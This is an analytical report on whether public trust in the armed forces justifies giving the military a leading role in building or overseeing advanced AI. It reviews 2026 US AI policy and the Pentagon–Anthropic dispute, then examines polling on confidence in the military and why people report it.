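# Public trust in the military and who should govern advanced AI

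## The military, civilian control and the argument from public trust

In most countries people express more confidence in their armed forces than in their government, their courts or large companies, and researchers have found a similar ranking for artificial intelligence (AI). *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (University of Queensland and KPMG, 2023) reports that, across 17 countries, between 76 and 82 per cent of people had confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public's interest, while a third had little or no confidence in governments and companies to do so. This raises the question of whether public trust could justify giving the military a leading role in developing or overseeing advanced AI. Advanced AI here means today's most capable general-purpose systems and their successors, up to systems that exceed human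 experts in most work.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump appealed to public trust in the military when he set rules for AI in the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he called the military "among the most trusted institutions in American life" and attributed that trust to a chain of command and accountability that runs from elections, through civilian and military leaders, to the people who carry out missions. The memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI, and Trump did not conclude that officers should govern the technology. That conclusion would require several further steps, and the first difficulty is that people use the word "military" for more than one thing.

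### What "the military" covers

The uniformed forces are soldiers, sailors, air crews and their officers, who live under military law and rise through a closed system of ranks. The defence ministry employs civilian officials who buy equipment, pay for research and write many of the rules that the uniformed forces follow. In the United States this ministry is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War and most people call the Pentagon. Both groups answer to politicians, namely a president or prime minister and a defence minister or secretary.

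Some government bodies are part military and part civilian. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's secret networks, belongs to the Defense Department. By custom, a serving general or admiral directs it, but many of its staff are civilians. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its best-known voice on AI, is also a civilian. He is a political appointee and a former executive of the ride-hailing company Uber.

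Pollsters seldom ask separately about recruits, generals and defence secretaries. They usually ask about "the military" or "the armed forces", and respondents decide whom to picture. The University of Queensland and KPMG reported their result for "defence organisations", a broader term that might also make people think of a ministry's laboratory or an arms manufacturer. Surveys of confidence in the military therefore measure only how far people say they trust the armed forces as an institution. Someone who expresses confidence because they admire soldiers has not given a view of the officials who negotiate contracts with AI companies.

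### Civilian control

Democracies deliberately put the armed forces under civilian control, meaning that elected or appointed civilians make policy, including decisions on the use of force, and the military carries it out. The historian Richard Kohn (1997) calls civilian control fundamental to democracy because it lets a nation base its purposes and institutions on the popular will rather than on the choices of military leaders. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such power over a general, who also commands the armed force needed to defy them.

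Kuehn and Levy, who study how democratic governments use their armies against security threats, define civilian control as political leaders' ability to decide what the military does and to oversee its actions. Oversight is easy to neglect. A minister who signs an order but cannot find out what officers did with it has only half of what the definition requires, and oversight is likely to be weaker when the subject is technical and secret.

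The American rebels of the 1770s had lived under a British army that suppressed colonial self-government, and the framers of the US Constitution regarded the military as a main threat to the new republic. They divided authority over it between an elected president, who commands the forces, and Congress, which raises and pays for them. Congress later restricted who may run the Defense Department. According to World Politics Review's *The Crisis in Civil-Military Relations Is Going Global*, serving generals may not become secretary of defense, and generals who retired less than ten years earlier may do so only in rare exceptions.

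One of those exceptions was James Mattis, a recently retired Marine general whom Trump chose for the post in 2016. The political scientist Peter Feaver wrote at the time that Mattis would "never become fully civilian", because the Marine Corps had formed his values, assumptions and friendships. *Mightier Than the Sword*, a book on civilian control, records that scholars of civil-military relations, or how armed forces, elected governments and the public deal with one another, nonetheless agreed that the circumstances warranted an exception. Feaver's objection was more about outlook than obedience. An officer may follow every order and still bring military habits to a civilian office. Theorists disagree about how civilians keep control over people who know more than they do about the work.

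Many autocracies also separate political leaders from the officers who plan wars and run daily military affairs. In China, the People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which party leader Xi Jinping chairs. But Chinese voters do not choose the party's leaders, so Kohn's reason for civilian control, that it ties the use of force to the popular will, does not apply there.

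### Four roles in advanced AI

A military can take part in AI in different ways, and a level of trust that would justify one might not justify another. As a **customer**, it buys systems that others have built and uses them for its own work. As a **guard**, it protects AI laboratories, their staff and their models from theft and sabotage. Thieves would mainly want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because whoever copies them has the model. As a **builder**, the military directs the development of AI, with its own researchers or through contractors. As an **overseer**, it decides which models other people may build, release or use, by licensing or forbidding them. Only a builder or an overseer leads, in the sense of setting the direction of the technology.

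At the end of 2026 the US military is mainly a buyer of advanced AI. In NSPM-11 Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, to buy from several suplliers, and to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade a system the forces depend on. The last instruction arose from a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first advanced models on the military's classified networks. According to Toh and Mullins's *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 and barred it from federal contracts because it would not loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use the software for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced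 its own agreement with the Pentagon and claimed that the contract contained the protections Anthropic had sought, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026).

The break took months to carry out. In September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The two sides were still fighting in court over the designation. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Staff can now use ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With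 the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on government records of dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that Biddle's outlet had to sue to obtain. The Pentagon can therefore punish a supplier, but can replace it only with another supplier. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a private subscription, accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

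The role of guard is newer, and companies can decline it. Trump directed the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to partner with "willing" companies and help secure their most advanced technology. The help may include threat intelligence, mock attacks, employee vetting and better protection for data centres. It also covers defence against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

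Private companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing such models. The White House memorandum allows agencies to develop AI internally where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Some commentators favour much more government development and cite the Manhattan Project, the secret programme under US Army command that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

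Oversight is the hardest role to assign, because several departments share it and part of the arrangement is secret. Trump established the basis for it on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials use a classified set of tests to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and determines whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026,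 *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Civilian agencies handle the rest of the government's oversight of advanced AI. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, has voluntary agreements with the major developers to test models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Commerce Department has also shown that it can stop a release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them away from the public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, links the controls partly to a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The department agreed to lift the controls at the start of July, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic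 models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Between those dates, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) that this is licensing in all but name. He reasons that once the government had punished one company, a "request" to the next carried a threat. He also objects to the secrecy. Officials completed the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and still had not by mid-October, when Conner wrote. A commentator in War on the Rocks, an outlet for security specialists, argues from the Anthropic episode that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models and that the United States needs the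 sort of formal review body that the June order avoided.

The military holds only part of this power. The NSA decides which models fall under the scheme, but the one measure that has removed a model from the market came from the Commerce Department. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has nevertheless vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. He sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, so he may have influence over export controls, a power his own department does not hold.

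In China, too, companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build the leading models. The People's Liberation Army is a customer, and the Communist Party's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages firms to share technology with it. A civilian regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversees generative AI services for the public, which companies must register with it before launch. Little is publicly known about who guards the laboratories. Because the party directs both the army and the regulator and can press companies to comply, the boundaries between these roles depend more on the party's choices than on law.

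### The argument in six premises

In neither country, then, do the armed forces lead the development of advanced AI, and their part in overseeing it is limited or indirect. The argument from public trust would give them more. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The public has high confidence in the military.
2. That confidence is well founded.
3. It extends to AI.
4. Being trusted confers some authority to govern.
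5. Armed forces are suited to the task.
6. Their leadership is compatible with civilian control and with peace.

The conclusion is that the military should have a leading part in building or overseeing advanced AI.

Premise 1 is about public opinion. If true, it would make any of the four roles easier for a government to defend publicly, but it would not be enough to show that any of them was wise. Premise 2 is about whether the military is competent, honest and accountable enough to deserve trust. If true, it would most support the customer and guard roles, which are closest to what armed forces already do when they operate dangerous equipment and keep secrets.

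The argument for the military as a builder or overseer of AI also depends on premise 3, because people may have come to trust soldiers by watching them fight wars or help after floods, work that differs from running a laboratory or a licensing office. The University of Queensland and KPMG asked about developing, using and governing AI, which correspond to the roles of builder, customer and overseer, but not guard.

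Premise 4 claims that trust helps give an institution normative legitimacy, which is a right to be obeyed that meets a defensible moral or political standard. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the institution has such a right. The premise matters most for the overseer, which needs a right to be obeyed because it gives orders to companies and citizens who have not agreed to obey it. A customer needs a budget and a willing seller, and a builder needs money and a mandate from the legislature.

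The role that premise 5 would support depends on the skill in question. Experience in protecting secrets would count in favour of the military as a guard. It would be weak evidence that the military could serve well as a builder, who must attract researchers and let them experiment, or as an overseer, who would have to judge models that doctors, teachers and programmers use. Premise 6 contains two claims, one about compatibility with civilian control and one about compatibility with peace. The first matters most for the overseer, since an institution that already holds the nation's weapons would also decide who else may have its most powerful technology. The second matters more for the builder, because other states may see a military AI programme as preparation for war and respond with their own. This is a case of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety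 make others less safe.

The argument for military leadership need not depend on public trust. The case for putting the Army in charge of the Manhattan Project rested on urgency and on what the Army could do. The project was secret, so public confidence in the Army played no part in the decision. An advocate who argues the same way about AI needs only premises 5 and 6. Premises 1 to 4 and the survey results matter only if public confidence is itself supposed to be a reason for giving the military power over AI.

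## How much confidence people have in their armed forces

The first premise, that the public has high confidence in the military, is the easiest of the six to check. Pollsters have asked Americans about it for half a century, and for the past 20 years they have also asked people in most other countries. The results differ by country and political party, and they also differ a good deal depending on which answers the interviewer offers.

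### The United States in 2026

Each summer the polling company Gallup telephones about 1,000 American adults and asks whether they have "a great deal, quite a lot, some, or very little" confidence in each of a list of institutions. Gallup reports the combined share who give the first two answers. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), that share was 61 per cent for the military, with 35 per cent having a great deal of confidence and 26 per cent quite a lot. Another 22 per cent had some and 15 per cent very little. The margin of error is 4 points.

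Of the 17 institutions on the list, only small business ranked above the military in public confidence, at 67 per cent. The police came third with 45 per cent. The presidency and the Supreme Court had 27 per cent each, and Congress had 9. Large technology companies, the closest match on the list to developers of advanced AI, had 20 per cent. That same month, Trump correctly counted the military among the country's most trusted institutions.

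Confidence differs sharply by party, however: 88 per cent of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, against 61 per cent of independents and 42 per cent of Democrats. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that this 46-point gap between the parties is wider than for any other institution except the presidency. Confidence was also higher among people aged 55 and over (72 per cent) than among those under 35 (45 per cent). Each party and age group contains only a few hundred respondents, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are too large to be due to sampling error.

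Premise 1 is therefore false for most Democrats and most young adults, if "high confidence" means one of Gallup's top two answers. Democrats still ranked the military third, behind small business (65 per cent) and higher education (50 per cent). Only 13 per cent of them had confidence in large technology companies.

The gap between the parties has opened quickly. Younis's *Confidence in U.S. Military Lowest in Over Two Decades*, published by Gallup, reports that 68 per cent of Republicans and 55 per cent of independents were confident in the military in June 2023. Democrats were in between, so fewer than 13 points separated the two parties. Republican confidence had fallen from 91 per cent to 68 per cent in three years. Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* reports that after Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, Republican confidence rose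 by 18 points in a year and Democratic confidence fell by 21.

The national figure barely changed, from 60 per cent in 2023 to 61, 62 and then 61, because gains in one party offset losses in the other. If the military's claim to govern AI were based on public confidence, it would have depended largely on Republicans in 2026, and their confidence has swung by more than 20 points within a few years.

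The results are gloomier in a second annual survey, run by the Ronald Reagan Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute asks Americans how much "trust and confidence" they have in the military, with four possible answers: a great deal, some, a little, or not much at all. The share who chose "a great deal" fell from 70 per cent in 2018 to 41 per cent in November 2026, according to Seck (2026), *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*, in Military Times. That is the lowest share since the survey began, although the military is still the most trusted institution in the survey, according to the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026).

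According to KPRC AM 950's *Confidence In U.S. Military Declines Amid Iran Conflict* (2026), the drop since 2025 was 8 points, and the share with at least "some" confidence also fell 8 points, from 77 to 69 per cent. Republicans were again about twice as likely as Democrats to have a great deal of confidence, at 58 per cent against 30.

Gallup found no comparable fall in June. Its interviews took place five months earlier, in a year of war with Iran, so confidence may have dropped over the summer and autumn. Gallup's total also combines "a great deal" and "quite a lot" of confidence, so it would not change if people moved from the first answer to the second. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the Reagan Institute's broader measure fell as well. Gallup's next reading, in mid-2027, should help show whether the decline is real and lasting.

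The Reagan Institute has also asked about particular tasks, which reveals differences that a general question about "the military" would miss. In its *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), 54 per cent had a great deal of confidence in the military's ability to keep the country safe and 49 per cent in its ability to win a war overseas. Only 38 per cent had as much confidence in its ability to act in a professional and nonpolitical manner, and 29 per cent in its ability to prevent a cyberattack from another country. Of the abilities listed, those last two are the closest to what the military would need to oversee AI and guard it.

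### The record since 1975

Gallup first asked Americans about their confidence in the military in 1975, the year the Vietnam War ended, and 58 per cent were confident. The military ranked second, behind organised religion (Carroll, 2005, *Confidence in the Military*). According to Gallup, confidence was lowest in November 1981, at 50 per cent, and highest in March 1991, at 85 per cent, just after the victory in the Gulf War.

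The Gulf War surge was brief. Another Gallup poll in 1991 found confidence at 69 per cent, and by 1997 it was 60, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Reported confidence in selected institutions*. The next rise lasted much longer. Confidence rose from 66 per cent in June 2001 to 79 per cent a year later, after the attacks of 11 September, and reached 82 per cent in both 2003 and 2009. It stayed above 70 per cent in almost every year until 2020, then fell to 69, 64 and finally 60 per cent in 2023, its lowest since 1997.

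Whether this is a decline depends on the starting year. The 2026 figure of 61 per cent is 21 points below that of 2009. It is 3 points above that of 1975, which is within the margin of error. Apart from one spike in 1991, every reading Gallup took between 1975 and mid-2001 was also between 50 and 69 per cent. The two decades after 2001, when roughly three in four Americans were confident in the military, look more like the exception.

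### How the wording changes the result

Gallup asks Americans about the military in a second survey, the World Poll, which uses a much simpler question with a yes or no answer. Interviewers name the respondent's country and ask "do you have confidence in each of the following, or not?", according to the survey catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN, 2019).

Gallup's *U.S.: Leader or Loser in the G7?* (2024) reports that 81 per cent of Americans said yes in 2023 when asked whether they had confidence in their armed forces. Younis found that only 60 per cent, 21 points fewer, gave one of the top two answers when Gallup asked a graded question in June of that year. The Reagan Institute's survey of November 2023 gives two more figures, depending on which answers are counted.

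| Question, 2023 | Answers counted as confidence | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup World Poll, yes or no | Yes | 81% |
| Reagan Institute, four grades | A great deal or some | 78% |
| Gallup's annual list, four grades | A great deal or quite a lot | 60% |
| Reagan Institute, four grades | A great deal | 46% |

The main reason for the gap is probably that the surveys treat people with only "some" confidence in the military differently. The World Poll makes them choose between yes and no, and most seem to choose yes. The graded question lets them answer "some", and Gallup leaves that answer out of its total. The 2026 results fit this explanation. That year 61 per cent expressed more than "some" confidence and 22 per cent said "some", which adds up to 83 per cent, close to the yes-or-no figure for 2023. The surveys also differ in ways other than wording. For instance, the World Poll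 includes people from the age of 15.

Confidence fell by nine points on both Gallup questions between 2021 and 2023. The yes-or-no figure fell from 90 to 81 per cent, according to a news report that AllSides' *Gallup* reproduces, and the graded figure fell from 69 to 60 per cent. Either question can be used to follow the trend, as long as the same one is used throughout. Comparing the 90 per cent of 2021 with the 60 per cent of 2023 would give a fall of 30 points, most of it due to the change of question.

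Premise 1, though, depends on the level of confidence, and an advocate can make that level look high or low by choosing which question to cite. "Four in five Americans have confidence in the military" and "fewer than half of Americans have a great deal of confidence in the military" were both true in 2023. Which is more relevant depends on what power the public would be giving the military. A person with some confidence in the armed forces might be content for them to buy AI systems and still not want them to decide which models everyone else may use. The stricter measures seem the better test for the roles of builder and overseer, and on those measures either a narrow majority of Americans or less than a majority have confidence in the military.

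From 1973, another series of polls used a third wording, which referred to the "people in charge of running" the military rather than the institution. Respondents had three possible answers. The share with a great deal of confidence in these leaders fell from 40 per cent in 1973 to 24 per cent in 1975, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics. When Gallup asked about the military itself in 1975, 58 per cent expressed confidence. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure counts only the top answer, but the two series do not show how much. The question about leaders is still relevant because they would direct an AI programme or a licensing office.

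### Confidence in other countries

The best evidence outside the United States is the World Poll, which uses the yes-or-no question that produces higher figures. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) reviews 20 years of its results. The median across countries for confidence in the military is 72 per cent, with small and large countries counted equally. Banks and other financial institutions come next at 63 per cent, followed by courts at 52, national governments at 50 and the honesty of elections at 49.

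Germany is the clearest exception among the G7 countries. In 2023 only 59 per cent of Germans had confidence in their armed forces, Newsweek reported from Gallup's data, compared with 86 per cent of people in France, 83 per cent in the United Kingdom, 80 per cent in Japan, 79 per cent in Italy and 78 per cent in Canada. Comparing answers to differently worded questions can easily mislead. Gallup's graded question put confidence in the United States at 60 per cent that year, almost the same as the German figure, but Americans were 22 points more confident than Germans when both answered the same yes-or-no question.

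Gallup also sorted 136 countries by political system, using ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy. About a fifth were liberal democracies, with fair elections and strong protection for civil liberties. A third were electoral democracies, which have weaker protections, and 45 per cent were autocracies. In 2025 median confidence in the military was at least 70 per cent in all three groups.

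One possible explanation is that people in autocracies are afraid to tell a stranger that they distrust the army. Gallup raises this possibility about confidence in governments, which has a median of 62 per cent in autocracies and 47 per cent in liberal democracies. There is no obvious reason why it should not also apply to the military. In some countries, questions about institutions are so sensitive that Gallup cannot ask them. Where it can, few people refuse to answer. In a World Poll file documented by IHSN, 0.4 per cent of about 829,000 responses on the military were refusals and 6.1 per cent were "don't know". But frightened respondents may say that they have confidence in the military because refusing to answer could itself look suspicious.

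Fear probably does not fully explain these answers. In the same autocracies, a median of only 47 per cent said they had confidence in the honesty of elections, 15 points lower than for the government. People giving only safe answers would presumably have expressed confidence in elections too. Gallup concludes that many people may sincerely favour their governments while recognising that they are autocratic, and many may be just as sincere about their armies.

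Neither explanation helps the argument from trust, because under both a high figure is weak evidence that an army is accountable, which is part of what premise 2 requires. If people answer honestly, they have about as much confidence in armies that answer to no freely elected government as in armies under democratic control. If fear inflates the answers, a pollster cannot tell a trusted army from a feared one. Median confidence in the honesty of elections is 64 per cent in liberal democracies, where elections are fairest, compared with 44 per cent in electoral democracies and 47 per cent in autocracies, but confidence in armies shows no such pattern. People may be judging something other than accountability, such as whether the army could defend the country, and an autocracy's army may do that well.

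### High rank and high confidence

An institution can be among the most trusted without being highly trusted. Carroll points out that the military ranked second on Gallup's list in 1981, when only half of Americans had confidence in it. Since 1989, either the military or small business has always ranked first, both when confidence in the military was at 82 per cent and when it was at 60.

Much of the military's present lead comes from the fall of other institutions. Between 1975 and 2026, the share of Americans with confidence in organised religion fell from 68 to 33 per cent, and the share with confidence in the Supreme Court fell from 49 to 27 per cent. Confidence in the military rose from 58 to 61 per cent, so its lead over the Supreme Court grew from 9 points to 34. Gallup's average for the 14 institutions it has tracked every year since 1993 is 27 per cent, one point above the record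 low. Gallup counts the military among the 12 of those 14 that are at or near their lowest points.

The fall in the level of confidence since the 2000s has weakened the claim that the public trusts the military enough to let it govern AI, but the military's rank still supports the claim that the public trusts it more than the companies. When Gallup added large technology companies to its list in 2020, 32 per cent of Americans had confidence in them and 72 per cent had confidence in the military, a difference of 40 points. By 2026 the figures had fallen to 20 and 61 per cent, a difference of 41 points.

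## Why people have confidence in the military

The second premise is that the public's confidence in the military is well founded, which depends on why people have it. If people trust the armed forces because they have seen them act competently and honestly, their trust is some evidence that the forces deserve it. Confidence that people express out of party loyalty, or because they think a pollster expects it, is little evidence either way.

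The main study of why Americans have high confidence in the military is *Thanks for your service* (2023), by the political scientist Peter Feaver, which uses his own survey data. In a Duke Today interview, also titled *Thanks for Your Service*, he listed six causes: patriotism, especially in wartime; performance, or the belief that the military is good at its job; professional ethics, or the belief that it behaves well; party affiliation; a personal connection to the military; and public pressure to support it. Only performance and professional ethics bear directly on whether the military deserves trust.

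### Performance and professional ethics

Scholars most often attribute confidence in the military to its performance. American confidence was low after defeat in Vietnam and rose as the military won quick victories in Grenada, Panama, the Gulf and Kosovo. But Burbach (2019), in *Partisan Dimensions of Confidence in the U.S. Military, 1973–2016*, points out that confidence was higher in 2016 than before the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though most Americans considered the later campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan unsuccessful.

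Margulies and Blankshain (2022), in *Specific Sources of Trust in Generals*, used two long-running surveys to test whether the military's performance explains public confidence in it. The American National Election Studies asked people to rate their feelings towards the military from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the General Social Survey asked how much confidence people had in its leaders. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought it was a mistake to enter the Vietnam War rose from 25 to 57 per cent, but average warmth towards the military fell only from 75 to 70. Confidence in military leaders did peak in 1991, around the victory in the Gulf War. However, both surveys recorded lower points in the 1980s than in the years just after Vietnam, which performance alone cannot explain.

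Margulies and Blankshain found that people who followed military affairs most closely did not react more than others to good and bad news, as they should have if people were judging the military's performance. During the Iraq War, confidence rose and fell in much the same way among people who were "very interested" in military policy and people who were "not at all interested". In 1968 the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, convinced many Americans that the war would be much harder than officials had told them. Yet that year 79 per cent of those paying attention to the war had positive feelings towards the military, compared with 70 per cent of those who were not.

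People may have blamed politicians for the military's failures. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, which Margulies and Blankshain cite, 90 per cent of Americans said that military leaders did a good job of preparing their personnel to protect the country at least some of the time. Members of Congress had the lowest rating for their own work, at 46 per cent. It is hard to tell whether the public trusts the military because it performs well or excuses its failures because it already trusts it.

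The evidence on ethics has the same weakness, though it comes closer to supporting premise 2 because it covers accountability. Half of Pew's respondents thought the military behaved unethically at least some of the time, while 81 per cent thought this of members of Congress. Fifty-seven per cent thought the military faced consequences for unethical behaviour, compared with 25 per cent for Congress. These are relative judgements, and the comparison with Congress favours the military. Trust also survived the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, a large bribery scandal in the Navy and repeated reports of sexual assault. In a survey reported by Task & Purpose, a military news site, only 9 per cent of people with low confidence in the military gave scandals, sexual assault or cover-ups as a reason.

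The newest survey fits the performance account better. In November 2026, the Reagan Institute found that overall confidence had dropped and that fewer Americans were confident the military could keep the country safe, win a war overseas or stay above partisan politics. This does not establish which decline caused the other, since a person who has soured on the military for some other reason will probably rate it lower on everything.

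### Patriotism and personal connection

People often rally to their armed forces in wartime, and confidence in the US military jumped during the Gulf War and again after 11 September. Both times the fighting also began with swift success, so it is hard to tell whether patriotism or the military's performance raised confidence. The war with Iran shows that people do not always rally. Neither Gallup nor the Reagan Institute recorded a rise in confidence in 2026, and by November the public was divided over US military action. Patriotism may raise confidence mainly when most people support the war.

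Personal connection to the military has a small but consistent effect on confidence in it. According to Margulies and Blankshain, people who knew someone who had recently served gave the military an average rating of 76 in 1968, and people who did not gave it 71. In 2004, 2008 and 2012, the gap between those who had served and those who had not was again about 5 points. This may be partly because people who already trust the military are more likely to join it, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the gap also existed when the government was drafting men for an unpopular war.

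Confidence among people with a connection to the military is ambiguous evidence that it is trustworthy. Relatives and friends of soldiers know more than most people about how the military behaves, but they also have reasons to be loyal to it. Few Americans now have such a connection. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and Feaver explained in the Sanford School of Public Policy's *America's 'High But Hollow' Military Support* that the military increasingly recruits from families already serving. He expects confidence to decline as older veterans die.

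Some scholars believe that distance from the military increases people's confidence in it. In what the sociologist Charles Moskos called "patriotism lite," citizens who no longer have to serve feel guilty that a few people bear the burden of war, and they make up for it with thanks, ceremonies, and perhaps flattering answers to pollsters. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021) describes a "warrior caste" whom Americans revere more, but more superficially, than they did the citizen-soldiers of earlier wars.

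Margulies and Blankshain argue that their results count against this account because the people closest to the military are the most positive about it. The results do rule out that high ratings come mainly from people with no connection to the military, but they do not explain why those people also rate it highly. From 2004 to 2012, Americans with no military experience gave the armed forces an average rating of 80 out of 100, compared with 86 from people who had served before 2001. Someone who has never served and knows little about the military must have reasons other than experience or knowledge for a rating of 80, and guilt could be one of them.

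### Party

Burbach used every General Social Survey from 1973 to 2016 to estimate how much each personal characteristic affected confidence in the military, holding the others constant. Party had become the best predictor, ahead of education, sex and race. Republicans were the most confident and independents the least. The gap between the parties widened after 11 September, when Republican confidence rose sharply and Democratic confidence ended up only slightly higher than before.

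He also found that supporters of both parties were more confident when their own party held the White House. In a 2005 Harris poll, people's opinion of President George W. Bush alone explained most of the variation in their confidence in the military. Supporters of both parties are rating the same armed forces, so to the extent that their confidence follows the presidency, it is a judgement of the commander-in-chief.

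Party leaders can also turn their supporters against the military. Feaver dates the fall in Republican confidence to September 2020, when Trump attacked the military's leaders and conservative commentators joined in. Trump was angry at criticism from retired generals he had appointed to high office. The timing fits, but Republican confidence could also have fallen because a Democratic president took office four months later, or because the US withdrawal from Afghanistan ended in chaos the following summer.

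Republican confidence recovered after Trump returned to office, while Democratic confidence fell. Gallup concludes that Americans' confidence in their institutions now "varies with who holds political power". The same poll suggests that many Democrats object less to the people who serve than to the institution or its leaders. About 70 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in military veterans, 9 points more than in the military itself, and 70 per cent of Democrats said they trusted leaders with military experience.

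### Public pressure and the list experiment

Survey respondents tend to give the answer they think others approve of, which is called social desirability bias. Golby and Feaver (2019), in *Thank You for Your Lip Service?*, looked for this bias in a survey of about 4,500 Americans. On Gallup's standard question about the military, 75 per cent chose one of the two most confident answers. Golby and Feaver told some respondents beforehand that the military was by far the country's most respected institution and that an overwhelming majority thought it a patriotic duty to support the troops. This raised the share reporting high confidence by about 10 points. They told others that confidence had fallen and that fewer people now felt this duty, which lowered the share by about 4 points.

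So some people adjust their answers to what they believe others think. They may not be lying, since learning that most people admire an institution can be a reason to think better of it. To find out whether respondents were hiding their real opinions, Golby and Feaver used a question that disguised each person's answer. When asked directly, 86 per cent of respondents agreed that they had "quite a lot of confidence" in the military, compared with 72 per cent when their answers were disguised. On these figures, social pressure accounted for up to 14 points of the stated confidence, or about one in six of the people who said they had it.

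Researchers usually disguise answers of this kind with a list experiment. Koehler, Grewal and Albrecht (2022), in *Who fakes support for the military?*, ran one by telephone in Tunisia in 2017, with 1,038 adults, and it went as follows:

1. They divided the respondents at random into two groups.
2. Interviewers read the first group a list of four institutions: the political parties, parliament, the police and the main trade union federation. Respondents said how many of the four had a good influence on the country, without saying which. The average was 1.31.
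3. The second group heard the same list with the armed forces added. The average was 1.68.
4. Because chance decided who was in which group, both should have liked the first four institutions about equally. The difference of 0.37 must therefore come from the armed forces, which means that about 37 per cent of people thought the military had a good influence.
5. When interviewers asked the same people directly about the military, 77 per cent said that its influence was good. The gap of 40 points is the estimate of how many overstated their support.

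People don't have to reveal their opinion of the military, because an answer of "two" could refer to any two institutions on the list. But someone who approves of none of them would reveal a dislike of the military by honestly answering "none". Such people might say "one" to be safe, which would make the military look more popular than it is and hide some of the bias. Koehler and colleagues conducted a second survey face to face in 2019, and chose different institutions partly to avoid this problem. This time, 95 per cent claimed to support the military a lot or a great deal, while the estimate from the list was 44 per cent.

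The method is also imprecise, because it compares the averages of two groups. The margin of error is about 9 points either way for the 37 per cent figure and about 15 for the 44 per cent figure. Even so, the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. In *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias was often below 10 points, so the American figure of 14 is somewhat high and the Tunisian figures are extreme.

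In Tunisia, supporters of the governing parties overstated their support for the military the most. In 2017 they were more likely than other voters to praise it when asked directly (82 per cent against 75) but apparently less likely to approve of it in the list experiment (30 per cent against 43). Koehler and colleagues suggest that the same thing could be happening in the United States, where people say they have more confidence in the military when their party is in power. If so, some of the Republicans who expressed confidence in 2026 were really expressing support for Trump.

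Subtracting 14 points from Gallup's latest figure of 61 per cent would not reliably give the true level of confidence. Golby and Feaver measured the bias in 2019, when confidence was higher, with a question that drew more agreement than Gallup's. The pressure may also have changed since then. A Democrat in 2026 may feel little need to praise the armed forces, or even some pressure to criticise them.

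### "High but hollow"

Feaver describes American support for the military as "high but hollow". He uses "hollow" mainly to mean that some people express confidence because they think it is the correct answer. He told Duke Today that confidence could fall quickly if it became acceptable to say the opposite. Golby and Feaver had earlier called the foundation of this confidence "more brittle" than most people realise.

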